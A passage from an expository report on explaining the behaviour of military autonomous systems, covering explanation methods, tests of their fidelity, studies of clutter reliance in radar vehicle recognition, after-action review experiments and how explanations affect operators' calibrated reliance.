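# Explaining the behaviour of military autonomous systems: what explanations are for, and what they cost

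## What counts as an explanation, and who in a military asks for one

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a human directing each one. Armed forces use such machines to scout, clear mines, guard ships and sometimes attack. An explanation is information that someone provides to help a person better understand why a system acted as it did, or why it would act in a certain way. Militaries want explanations to find faults, help operators know when to rely on the machine, help commanders decide whether to use it, assign responsibility after an incident, and show before fielding that the system is fit for use. An explanation that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another.

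Autonomy in weapons is decades old and can be easy to understand. The close-in gun on a warship is the last defence against incoming missiles. Its radar measures the speed and course of an approaching object, and the gun fires if these fall within limits that engineers set in advance. A sailor supervises. Under the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the gun fits the category of supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vessels against sudden or massed attack. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that the Harpy arguably met the Pentagon's present definition of an autonomous weapon, because once activated it could select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

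Newer machines rely on trained software. Russia's V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous in 2025, can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets when jamming has cut the radio link. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026). Officials maintain, however, that the department's current AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

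Many of the newer machines differ from the gun in having a learned policy, which is a rule, acquired by training, for picking an action in each situation. Saulières (2025) gives the usual formal description in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. At each moment the system is in a state *s*, a list of features such as position, speed, battery charge and sensor readings. The policy π turns that state into an action, π(*s*) = *a*, or into a probability for each possible action. In reinforcement learning, the training method covered by the survey, the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts π to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so training aims to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

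For any complicated task, engineers approximate π with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with weights set by training. A drone can learn to avoid radar because doing so earned reward in training, without anyone writing a rule that tells it to. The habit is spread across a great many weights, none of which means "radar", so an engineer can print out every weight and still not know why the drone turned. Marijan (2025) describes this as the "black box" problem in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI.

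### One drone, one unexpected turn

Suppose a small unarmed reconnaissance drone has orders to fly north along a road and photograph it. Twelve minutes out, it turns east and crosses a ridge, leaving the rest of the road unphotographed. Its receiver may have picked up an air-defence radar. A headwind may have left it too little battery to finish the route and return. An enemy may have fed it a false satellite position. Or conditions may have been ordinary and its trained policy flawed, perhaps because turning at ridges happened to earn reward in the simulator. Someone who sees only the drone's position on a map cannot tell which of these happened.

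People discussing such a case can easily misunderstand one another because the terms have no settled meanings. Marijan notes that for some governments "transparency" means disclosing how they test and evaluate their systems, while for others it means that their own commanders understand a system well enough to intervene. Engineers also use "explainability" and "interpretability", which overlap in meaning. The drone example helps distinguish the main ideas.

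Display transparency is real-time information about a system's current actions, plans and predictions. An operator's screen might show, for example, "heading east, avoiding radar, back on route in six minutes." The term comes from *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee's review of research on how people and AI systems work together. The report contrasts display transparency with explainability, which provides information "in a backward-looking manner" on the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind an action. An explanation of the turn east would come later, perhaps in an after-action review, a structured discussion of what the unit planned, what happened and why. There the crew might learn which sensor reading led the policy to choose the turn, and how strong that reading had to be.

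This distinction is not perfectly sharp. The words "avoiding radar" on the screen already give part of a reason, and the committee allows that an explanation can accompany a recommendation before anyone acts on it. In practice, the time available is what matters. In the committee's opinion, people in fast-moving military situations will decide mainly from the display, and explanations will mostly improve their mental model (their working picture of how a system behaves, where it succeeds and where it fails) for the next occasion. This is expert judgement rather than an experimental result, and the committee records a dispute about it. Some researchers expect systems that keep learning to change faster than the crew can update its mental model, so that the crew will need more information in real time. Others reply that a crew in a demanding fight has no attention to spare, and must get its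 understanding from training and briefings beforehand or from debriefs afterwards.

A model is interpretable if it is simple or structured enough that a person can follow its workings directly. If the drone flew by a decision tree with a dozen branches, an engineer could find the branch that led east. A neural network has no such branch, so engineers use a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. They might, for example, train a small decision tree to imitate the network and then read the tree. Marijan stresses that the imitation is only an approximation. An explanation's fidelity is how accurately it describes what the model computed. A tree could agree with the network on 98 flights in a hundred but disagree on the flight with the turn, the only one that anybody asked about.

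Predictability is how well a person can foresee what the system will do in given conditions, whether or not they know why. A sergeant who has flown the drone fifty times may know that it always leaves the road near that ridge, and may plan around this without knowing the cause. Conversely, an engineer may be able to reconstruct one turn in full but not foresee the next. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, treats predictability and understandability as separate demands, that AI should do what people expect and that it should do so for intelligible reasons. The National Academies include both in their definition of transparency. That is harmless as a convention, but it can mislead when someone runs a test, because people who can recite a system's reasons have not shown that they can foresee its behaviour.

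### The forms that an explanation can take

The oldest form of explanation is a trace of the rules a system followed. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, justified its advice by listing the chain of rules that had led to it. A trace from a drone that ran on written rules could show that the radar signal was above the threshold, so the drone treated the area as defended and went around it. Such a trace has high fidelity because it lists the rules the system used. According to the National Academies, MYCIN's traces improved trust and insight but fell short of what people want from an explanation. At worst, a full account of a machine's reasoning overwhelms the listener with steps they did not ask for or cannot follow. A neural network cannot produce this kind of trace because it has no written rules to list.

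For a learned policy, engineers can draw a heat map that shades the parts of a camera image, or the entries in a list of sensors, that most affected the turn. One way to find these inputs is to disturb them. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies two such methods to a learned policy for treating patients, and both would also work on a drone's policy. In the permutation method, an analyst shuffles the values of one feature among many recorded observations, leaves everything else alone, and measures how much the policy's choices change. In the pruning method, the analyst cuts every connection leading out of one input and measures how the system's behaviour changes. If most eastward turns vanish once the analyst has shuffled the radar readings, the turns depend on radar, but someone who knows the tactics has to judge whether they should.

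A contrast explains why a system did one thing rather than another. It is often a counterfactual, which describes a change in the input that would have changed the action. For example, the drone would have stayed over the road if the radar signal had been half as strong. Saulières remarks that work on learned policies contains comparatively few methods of this type. The gap is awkward because users would ask for such explanations. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), an account of the Pentagon research agency's work on the subject, list the questions that a user with a task would put to an AI system, and "Why not something else?" comes directly after "Why did you do that?"

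A summary of the whole policy describes how the drone behaves in general, rather than why it made a single turn. It might consist of a few recorded episodes, or of a sentence such as "The drone leaves its route when it detects a radar or when its battery falls below a third." Whoever makes the summary has to choose what to show, and a poor choice will leave out the behaviour that later surprises people. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a common approach, which is to pick out critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference to the total reward. Analysts can estimate this difference from the scores that the policy assigns to each action. The choice matters a lot if flying on scores 0.9 and turning scores 0.1, but very little if the scores are 0.51 and 0.49.

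A statement of confidence, such as "turn east, 0.62", is the easiest form of explanation to produce and barely counts as one. It shows how strongly the policy favoured the turn, but not why. Gunning and Aha use a picture labelled "cat" with a probability of 0.93 to illustrate what users had before explainable AI, which left all their questions unanswered. The National Academies discuss confidence mostly as something for the live display, where it fits better. A low figure can prompt a person to look again, but a high one tends to reassure people more than it should, because a network can attach a high score to a mistake.

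### Who asks, and when

The Pentagon's directive calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in his commentary on the directive that this wording was new, and connected it with the rise of deep neural networks since the first version of 2012. "Explainable by" means that the personnel themselves can explain the technology, which is a good deal more than having a machine offer them reasons. The phrase does not specify which personnel are relevant. A separate paragraph, on the interface, calls for transparent feedback on system status, so the directive in effect separates display from explanation, much as the National Academies do.

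The directive does not apply to the drone over the road, because it excludes unarmed platforms. The department's 2020 AI ethical principles are broader. Their "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of any AI capability the department deploys. According to Just Security, the Pentagon was reviewing the directive in July 2026, so the wording on explanation may change.

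The drone's developer wants to know what caused the turn so that they can remove the cause if it is a fault. The developer has days to replay the flight in a simulator and is trained to read a heat map. The tester cares less about a single turn than about the conditions that produce turns, because the tester must judge before fielding whether the drone will work as expected in realistic surroundings and against an enemy who adapts. The tester's findings may go into an assurance case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, lawful and effective for a stated use.

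An operator whose drone is flying the wrong way has seconds to decide whether to let it go on or take over. Ideally the operator has calibrated reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A commander planning for tomorrow has to decide whether the drone will cover a road if the brigade needs pictures by noon, or whether to send a patrol. Marijan asks whether a commander needs to understand how each node of an AI system connects to the others. Surely not for this decision, because the commander needs to know the drone's limits, and a diagram of the network would not reveal them.

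The investigator is the last to ask for an explanation and perhaps has the most at stake. Suppose a platoon drove up the unphotographed stretch of road and into an ambush. The investigator has to establish what the drone's sensors registered, what the policy computed from it, who set the limits on the drone's behaviour, and who already knew that it tended to leave its route. A plausible explanation with low fidelity does harm here because it may shift blame onto the wrong person. If the drone had been armed, there would also be a legal issue. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), an essay on the law of war, raises the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating, meaning that it tells lawful targets from unlawful ones, when nobody can explain its outcome.

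| Person | Question about the turn | Moment | Useful form of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What caused it, and is it a fault? | Before fielding, and after a mission that went wrong | Heat map of influential inputs; contrasts from replayed flights |
| Tester | In which conditions does the drone leave its route, and how often? | Before fielding | Summary of the policy, with critical states as a guide to what to test |
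| Operator | What is it doing now, and should I take over? | During the mission | Live display of action, intention and confidence; fuller reasons in training and debriefing |
| Commander | Can I count on it for the next mission? | Before the mission | Short summary of the policy that states where the drone fails |
| Investigator | What did it detect and compute, and who knew of the risk? | After the mission | Recorded data; a rule trace if the system has rules; otherwise a contrast of proven fidelity |

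All of these explanations have drawbacks. An operator who stops to read reasons is not watching the aircraft, and an enemy who learns what makes the drone turn can make it turn. For each row of the table, we therefore ask whether the explanation achieves its purpose and what problems it creates.

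## Explanations for developers and testers who look for faults

Developers and testers are better placed to use an explanation than anyone else in a military, because they can run the system again. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) doubts that explanations do much for the soldiers who deploy AI systems, but accepts that they help the people who design and troubleshoot those systems.

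Developers and testers use explanations to start an investigation. When the system behaves in an unwanted way, an explanation suggests a cause. The tester then changes only that cause and runs the system again. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the team has found a fault, which it can fix and retest. If the behaviour stays the same, the team has to look for another cause. The explanation is only a hypothesis until it is tested by the rerun, and a team that skips this step may spend weeks repairing a fault that the system never had.

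### A classifier that uses the terrain

Suppose the reconnaissance drone carries a classifier, a network that labels each vehicle in its photographs as a tank or a truck. It labelled 98 of every 100 test photographs correctly before fielding, but in a field trial it reports several parked trucks as tanks. The developer first has to find out whether the mistakes have anything in common. Developers may have to sift through thousands of failures, many of them random one-offs, and then look for more evidence of any pattern they spot (Cabrera, 2021). In this case, all the mislabelled trucks stood at the edge of a wood.

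The developer makes a heat map for each photograph the network got wrong. Most of the maps show strong shading along the trees and weak shading on the truck, which suggests that the network uses the trees. The training photographs make this more plausible. Most of the tanks in them stand beside woods and most of the trucks are on open roads, so a network could score well just by telling trees from roads. The test photographs came from the same places, so they could not reveal this fault. But other causes are possible. The trees may have shaded the trucks until their outlines resembled a tank's, or branches may have hidden the wheels. The heat map may also be a poor description of the network.

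The team can find out whether the system relies on terrain by taking new photographs in which only the terrain differs. They photograph one truck and one tank, each by a wood and on open ground, in the same pose and light.

| New photograph | Label if the network uses the terrain | Label if the network uses the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Truck by the wood | Tank | Truck |
| Truck on open ground | Truck | Truck |
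| Tank by the wood | Tank | Tank |
| Tank on open ground | Truck | Tank |

A photograph of a tank on open ground is the most informative, because nobody has yet seen the classifier mislabel one. If the classifier labels it a truck, shade and branches cannot be the reason. A team that cannot take new photographs can cut vehicles out of old ones and paste them onto other backgrounds. As a control, it should also paste a truck from one open field onto another. If the label changes there too, the pasting itself has affected the classifier's output, and the test cannot show whether the trees matter.

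If the terrain is causing the errors, the developers can collect photographs of each vehicle on each kind of ground and retrain the network. They then need to test it in places that are not in the training photographs, since it may only have learned more backgrounds. They should also repeat the tests that the old network passed, because retraining can break something that used to work.

### The same fault in real radar images

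Researchers have found this fault in networks tested on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that the US Air Force and DARPA released in the 1990s. Networks now label about 99% of its standard test images correctly. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reviews the earlier work and adds new experiments. Heiligers and Huizing made heat maps for a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that for six of the ten vehicles it relied on clutter, the radar echo from the surrounding ground. Such a finding should be followed by a test like the one Belloni and colleagues ran. They removed the clutter from the images they gave to a trained network, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. When they masked the vehicle instead, accuracy fell to 27%, so the ground mattered almost as much as the vehicle.

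An image with a blank background is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the blanking itself may have caused part of that fall in accuracy. Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter instead of deleting it, and accuracy still dropped to between 50% and 60%.

Shaya measured how well a network could identify a vehicle from the background alone. With the vehicle and most of its surroundings blanked out, leaving a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide, a network still named the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Shaya trained this network on the blanked images, so the result shows how much a network can learn from the background, but not how much a network trained on whole images relies on it. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better than an ordinary one on whole images but reached 79.2% with the vehicle hidden, a difference that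 the standard test score would not have revealed.

A newer data set, ATRNet-STAR, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in several scenes, so it can be used to test how changes in terrain affect recognition. Networks trained on images from two simple scenes scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes but 22.8% on images from three cluttered ones. When Shaya trained and tested networks on the vehicle alone, with the rest of the image blank, accuracy in the cluttered scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had therefore been misleading the networks, as the data set's creators had suspected.

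However, hiding the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. Some of the remaining loss may come from the ground, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle took up about 45. Even so, a developer who saw the heat map, fixed the background and stopped there would probably have left most of the problem unsolved.

Some causes of error do not appear on a heat map, because the map does not show how an image differs from the training images. One is a change in the angle at which the radar looks down. Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and changed only the angles. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. A developer could have suspected this cause from the flight records, without any explanation of the network.

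In a further test, 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training images at the test angle, and the other 10 had training images only from 45 degrees away. Accuracy on these 10 was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle. The network misclassified 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30 types. A tester who checked only those 30 would have measured 69% accuracy and had no reason to worry about the other 10.

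### How heat maps, local surrogates and policy summaries work

The simplest heat map uses the gradient. For each pixel *i*, the software calculates |∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*|, which is how strongly the network's score *f* for a label responds to a tiny change in the pixel's value *xᵢ*. Pixels with larger values are shaded more strongly. The result is often speckled, so many developers prefer Grad-CAM, which Heiligers and Huizing used. Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network that keeps the picture's layout at a coarser resolution. The layer has many channels, each responding to a different pattern. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average effect on the label's score, adds the channels together, and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.

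Another approach is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the score falls. This can mislead when two parts of the image carry the same information. If the hull and the trees are each enough for the label "tank", covering either one changes little, so neither appears important on the resulting map.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, can divide a classifier's score among the parts of an image by trying every combination of covered and visible parts. Suppose the score for "tank" is 0 with everything covered, 4 with only the hull visible, 6 with only the trees visible, and 8 with both. Uncovering the hull adds 4 if the trees are covered and 2 if they are visible, which averages 3. Uncovering the trees adds 6 if the hull is covered and 4 if it is visible, which averages 5. The two averages add up to the full score of 8, and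 the trees account for five eighths of it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, made this calculation for MSTAR, dividing each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter, which is the ground around them. Across eight networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the largest clutter share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a team that chose its network by test accuracy would have picked the one most dependent on clutter.

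Li and colleagues then tested whether brightness explained some of this reliance on clutter. Vehicle types differed in brightness relative to their backgrounds, and these differences were the same in the training and test images. The researchers rescaled the clutter to remove this clue but left its texture intact. The clutter's share fell, which confirmed that brightness was one cause. The larger networks still relied heavily on clutter, probably by using its texture.

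A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The best-known method for building one is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME needs no access to the network's weights. Gunning and Aha describe it as inferring an explanation from the inputs and outputs of a black box. For a photograph, it works as follows:

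1. The software divides the photograph into patches, perhaps fifty of them.
2. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for the label in question.
4. It fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches are visible, and gives more importance to copies that resemble the original.

The software chooses the simple model *g* that minimises Σ π(*z*)[*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*), where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's score for copy *z*, π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty that grows with the number of patches *g* uses. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. If the trees get a weight of 0.5 and the hull 0.1, the developer has a reason to test how the trees affect the classifier. The same procedure can explain the drone's sudden turn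 if the software makes small changes to the radar signal, battery charge and wind instead of greying out patches.

The surrogate describes the network only near the chosen case and may be quite wrong about another photograph. The copies are also generated at random, so a second run can produce different weights. A developer should repeat the procedure before acting on the result.

Heat maps and surrogates explain one output at a time, but a drone's policy chooses thousands of actions in a flight. The software makes a policy summary by running the policy through many simulated flights and recording each state with the policy's scores *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the available actions. It then ranks the states by the gap max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*) and keeps those with the largest gaps as the critical states. It drops near-duplicates and shows each remaining state in a short clip that includes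 a few seconds before and after. The tester can then watch ten clips instead of hundreds of hours of flight.

A summary that picks moments by the gap between the policy's scores for different actions can miss faults, because the scores come from the policy under test. If the policy wrongly scores a turn towards a hillside almost the same as flying on, the gap is small and the summary leaves out the moment the tester needed to see. Testers can reduce this risk by adding clips of every crash and a random sample of ordinary flight.

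### When an explanation does not describe the model

All of these methods produce something that looks like an explanation even when its fidelity is low. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two almost identical heat maps, one explaining why the network might label the picture "Siberian husky" and the other why it might label it "transverse flute". She also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate.

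Each map may correctly show which pixels affect its label, but neither shows how the network used those pixels, so neither gives a reason to prefer "husky" to "flute". Similarly, strong shading on the hull should not reassure the developer that the drone's classifier chose the right label, because a second map made for the wrong label may shade the hull as well.

Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and made the maps again. This erases what the network learned, so a map that describes it should change completely. In the other test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, such a network has to fit noise instead of learning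 meaningful features, so its maps should look different from those of a properly trained one.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a method popular for its crisp pictures, failed because its maps barely changed even when most of the network was random. It behaved much like an edge detector, which outlines whatever is in the photograph. This failure is dangerous because a developer who sees a sharp outline of a tank will naturally think that the network recognises tanks, although the outline comes from the photograph.

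A map that passes these tests depends on the model, but it can still misrepresent it. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes two further checks. In a white-box check, the developer applies the method to a model whose workings are known, such as a decision tree, and sees whether the explanation matches those workings. In a deletion test, the developer removes or alters the features that the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is right, this should change the output more than doing the same to low-ranked features.

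A deletion test needs a comparison, since altering almost any feature may change the output a little. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) compared features chosen by the ExIFFI method with features chosen at random. Altering ExIFFI's top feature changed the model's score 23.8 times as much as altering a random one. With twenty features, the ratio fell to 12.2, because a larger random selection is more likely to include something important. This is a strong result for ExIFFI, but it does not show that other methods would do as well.

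These checks concern the method, and a developer still has to test each claim drawn from an explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how researchers used heat maps to explain agents that play Atari video games, and found that the researchers' accounts were often subjective and impossible to disprove. Atrey and colleagues turned such accounts into hypotheses and tested them with counterfactual changes to the game. They concluded that heat maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it. According to Gunning and Aha, one team in DARPA's programme built such experiments into its explanations from the start. It systematically included or removed concepts that a user would recognise, and measured the effect on the network.

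*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that explanations do not reliably get better at picking out the right part of an image as models grow. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a checklist for anyone who publishes explanations of this type. The checklist includes at least one of Adebayo's randomisation tests, one measure of fidelity, one measure of stability, and a list of the method's known failures that could apply. The paper also warns against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a method that is largely insensitive to the model's weights. A military tester could reasonably demand the same before an explanation goes into an assurance case.

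### After-action reviews of an AI agent

Many people who assess military systems know tactics well but understand very little about neural networks. A group at Oregon State University spent several years studying how such people could find an agent's faults, with funding from DARPA. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, summarises the studies.

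In the first experiment, 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose which of four areas to attack. Some saw heat maps, some saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each choice, some saw both and some saw neither. At the end they described how the agent worked. Only those who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw none. The participants also tried to predict each of the agent's moves, and the reward bars helped with this more than the heat maps did. Success varied widely from one decision to the next, though, and nobody seemed to improve with practice.

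Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) suspected that people needed a procedure for working through explanations as well as the explanations themselves. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, they adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s. The Army reviews a unit as a group, whereas AAR/AI guides one person who is judging an agent. A facilitator explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the assessor says what should happen, watches and describes what the agent does, studies the explanation, and says why the agent acted as it did and what should change.

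*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this procedure helps. The 65 participants had each played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a class in AI. They watched an agent lose a game based on StarCraft II, in which two sides buy troops and send them down two lanes to attack the enemy's bases. Before acting, the agent builds a tree of the futures it predicts would follow from various moves. All participants saw the same part of this tree for two of the agent's decisions and had to find flaws in its reasoning.

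The tree contained ten known bugs. In one, the agent predicted that a damaged base would regain its health, which the rules do not allow. The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to follow the review procedure and 32 to work without it. The first group answered extra questions about what happened, why, and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the tree before moving to the next, and could add their own labels to the problems they found.

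The researchers gave one point for locating a bug and another for describing it correctly. Recall is the share of the available points that a participant earned. Precision compares those points with the number of problems the participant reported.

| Average per participant | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23% | 8% |
| Precision | 18% | 12% |

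The difference in recall was large and very unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.0001), while the difference in precision only just reached the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.046). People who followed the procedure did better on all ten bugs. Their average recall was about three times as high, and their odds of finding any particular bug were almost six times as high. Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely to find a bug, which overstates the difference because odds are not probabilities.

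The procedure clearly helped, but people still missed most of the bugs, even though the task was easier than real testing. Participants in pilot sessions had rarely found some of the natural bugs, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten. They also hid large parts of the tree but kept the parts that contained bugs. However, the precision figures look a little worse than they should. Someone who correctly reported the same bug four times got credit for only one report, but all four counted towards the total, which gives a precision of 25%.

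Everyone in this experiment saw the explanations, so it measures the value of the procedure but not how people would have done without explanations. It also cannot show which part of the procedure helped, because the people who used it got the questions, the fixed order and the labels together, and also spent more time on the task. The labels give some indication, since participants whose labels referred to the game's rules, to arithmetic or to the agent's predictions tended to find more bugs. One of them noticed that the tree showed six marines when it should have shown nine. This kind of checking requires an explanation with concrete claims, such as a predicted number of troops, which a heat map does not contain.

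The participants could not change anything and rerun the agent, so their reports were only hypotheses. A developer who received them would have to test each one, and many would not lead to a fault. Testing them all is acceptable when a rerun takes a minute in a simulator, but expensive when every test needs an aircraft, a crew and a day on the range.

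## Explanations for operators who must decide when to rely on the system

An operator who doubts an explanation in the middle of a mission usually cannot run the system again to check it, as a tester can. When a drone turns east, or a planning aid recommends one vehicle over another, the operator must accept or overrule the decision using whatever information is on the screen. An explanation is useful here if it leads the operator to accept more of the system's right decisions and overrule more of its wrong ones.

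Helping operators decide when to rely on a system is different from making them trust it more. More trust helps an operator who keeps rejecting good advice, but it harms one who already accepts bad advice. Operators of the Patriot air-defence system once trusted its targeting and shot down a Royal Air Force jet. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022), a survey of research on when people should accept a machine's advice, cites the accident as an example of excessive trust. An explanation that raised the crew's trust further would have made such a mistake more likely.

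### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Much of the research on this problem starts from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). *Trust in automation and automation designers* (Culley and Madhavan, 2013) quotes its definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does, such as letting the drone fly on east. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complicated, or the situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand the system completely, as is the case for most operators of a learned policy.

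*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports Lee and See's view that trust has three foundations. Performance is the system's record, such as how often a drone has come back with the pictures it was sent to take. Process is how the system works, and whether its method suits the task and the operator's goals. Purpose is what the designers built the system for, and whether the operator is using it for that. The operator can judge performance from a log of past flights, while an explanation of a decision mostly concerns process.

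Operators can also come to trust a system for reasons that have little to do with its merits. The National Academies describe three kinds of trust, drawn from Lee and See. Affective trust comes from feeling, analogic trust from a resemblance to something familiar, and analytic trust from following the reasoning. A pilot can therefore come to trust a system because its explanations sound like a pilot's, whatever their content. Only analytic trust depends on whether the reasoning holds up, and it takes the most time and attention, which an operator may not have.

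The goal is calibrated reliance, and to measure it researchers sort each recommendation into one of four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance | Disuse |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance, or "misuse" | Correct rejection |

Lee and See call the two failures "misuse" and "disuse". They add that reliance is often a matter of degree. An operator may let the drone continue but watch it more closely, or let it continue for five minutes and then decide again. The table omits these differences of degree, which makes measurement much easier.

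Cancro and colleagues point out that an operator who knows an aid was right in 99 tests out of 100 still cannot tell whether its current recommendation is wrong. The figure also does not show whether the current situation resembles the ones in the test. To calibrate their reliance, operators need information that differs between cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong.

### One hundred recommendations

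Suppose an aid gives an operator 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one is a good outcome. Without explanations, the operator accepts 72 of the right recommendations and rejects 12 of the wrong ones, for 84 good outcomes. The operator also accepts the other 8 wrong ones, for 80 acceptances in all.

With an explanation that helps tell good advice from bad, the operator accepts 76 of the right recommendations and rejects 16 of the wrong ones. Good outcomes rise to 92, but the operator still accepts 80 recommendations in total, because four more of them are right and four fewer are wrong. Anyone who judged the explanation by how often the operator accepted the aid's recommendations would conclude that it had no effect.

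If the explanation is merely persuasive, the operator again accepts 76 of the right recommendations but rejects only 4 of the wrong ones. Acceptances rise to 92 and good outcomes fall to 80.

| | No explanation | Calibrating explanation | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Good outcomes | 84 | 92 | 80 |
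| Acceptances | 80 | 80 | 92 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Bias, *c* | −0.5 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

The aid would also have achieved eighty good outcomes without supervision. The operator with the persuasive explanation still catches four mistakes, but also rejects four good recommendations, which cancels the benefit. A military that judged interfaces by counting acceptances would nevertheless have rated this one its most successful.

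The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how inclined they are to give one answer. Let *H* be the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and *F* the share of wrong ones that the operator accepts. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Then

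*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d′* means the operator is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower *c* means the operator agrees more readily with any advice, right or wrong. The calibrating explanation raises *d′* by almost one and barely changes *c*, while the persuasive one halves *d′* and greatly lowers *c*.

Counting good outcomes gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but they are seldom equally serious when weapons are involved. Suppose that accepting wrong advice is *k* times as bad as rejecting right advice, and that a recommendation has a probability *p* of being right. Accepting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*k*, and rejecting it has an expected loss of *p*, so the operator should accept only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If accepting wrong advice is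 four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. That is the aid's average in the example, so the operator would need some sign that a recommendation was more likely than usual to be right before accepting it.

Researchers often ask participants how much they trust the system, but the answers are a poor guide to whether people follow its advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 experiment on compliance with automated advice, found a fairly low correlation between trust ratings and compliance. An earlier meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens found an even lower one. One reason for the weak correlation is that a heavy workload can make people comply more without trusting the system more. To find out whether an explanation improves reliance, researchers therefore have to include some wrong advice in the test and count how much of it people reject.

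### Three levels of information on the display

The best-known scheme for deciding what to show an operator is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It adapts an older theory by Mica Endsley, in which a person becomes aware of a situation by noticing its elements, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues asked what a machine's display must contain for an operator to be aware of the machine in the same three ways.

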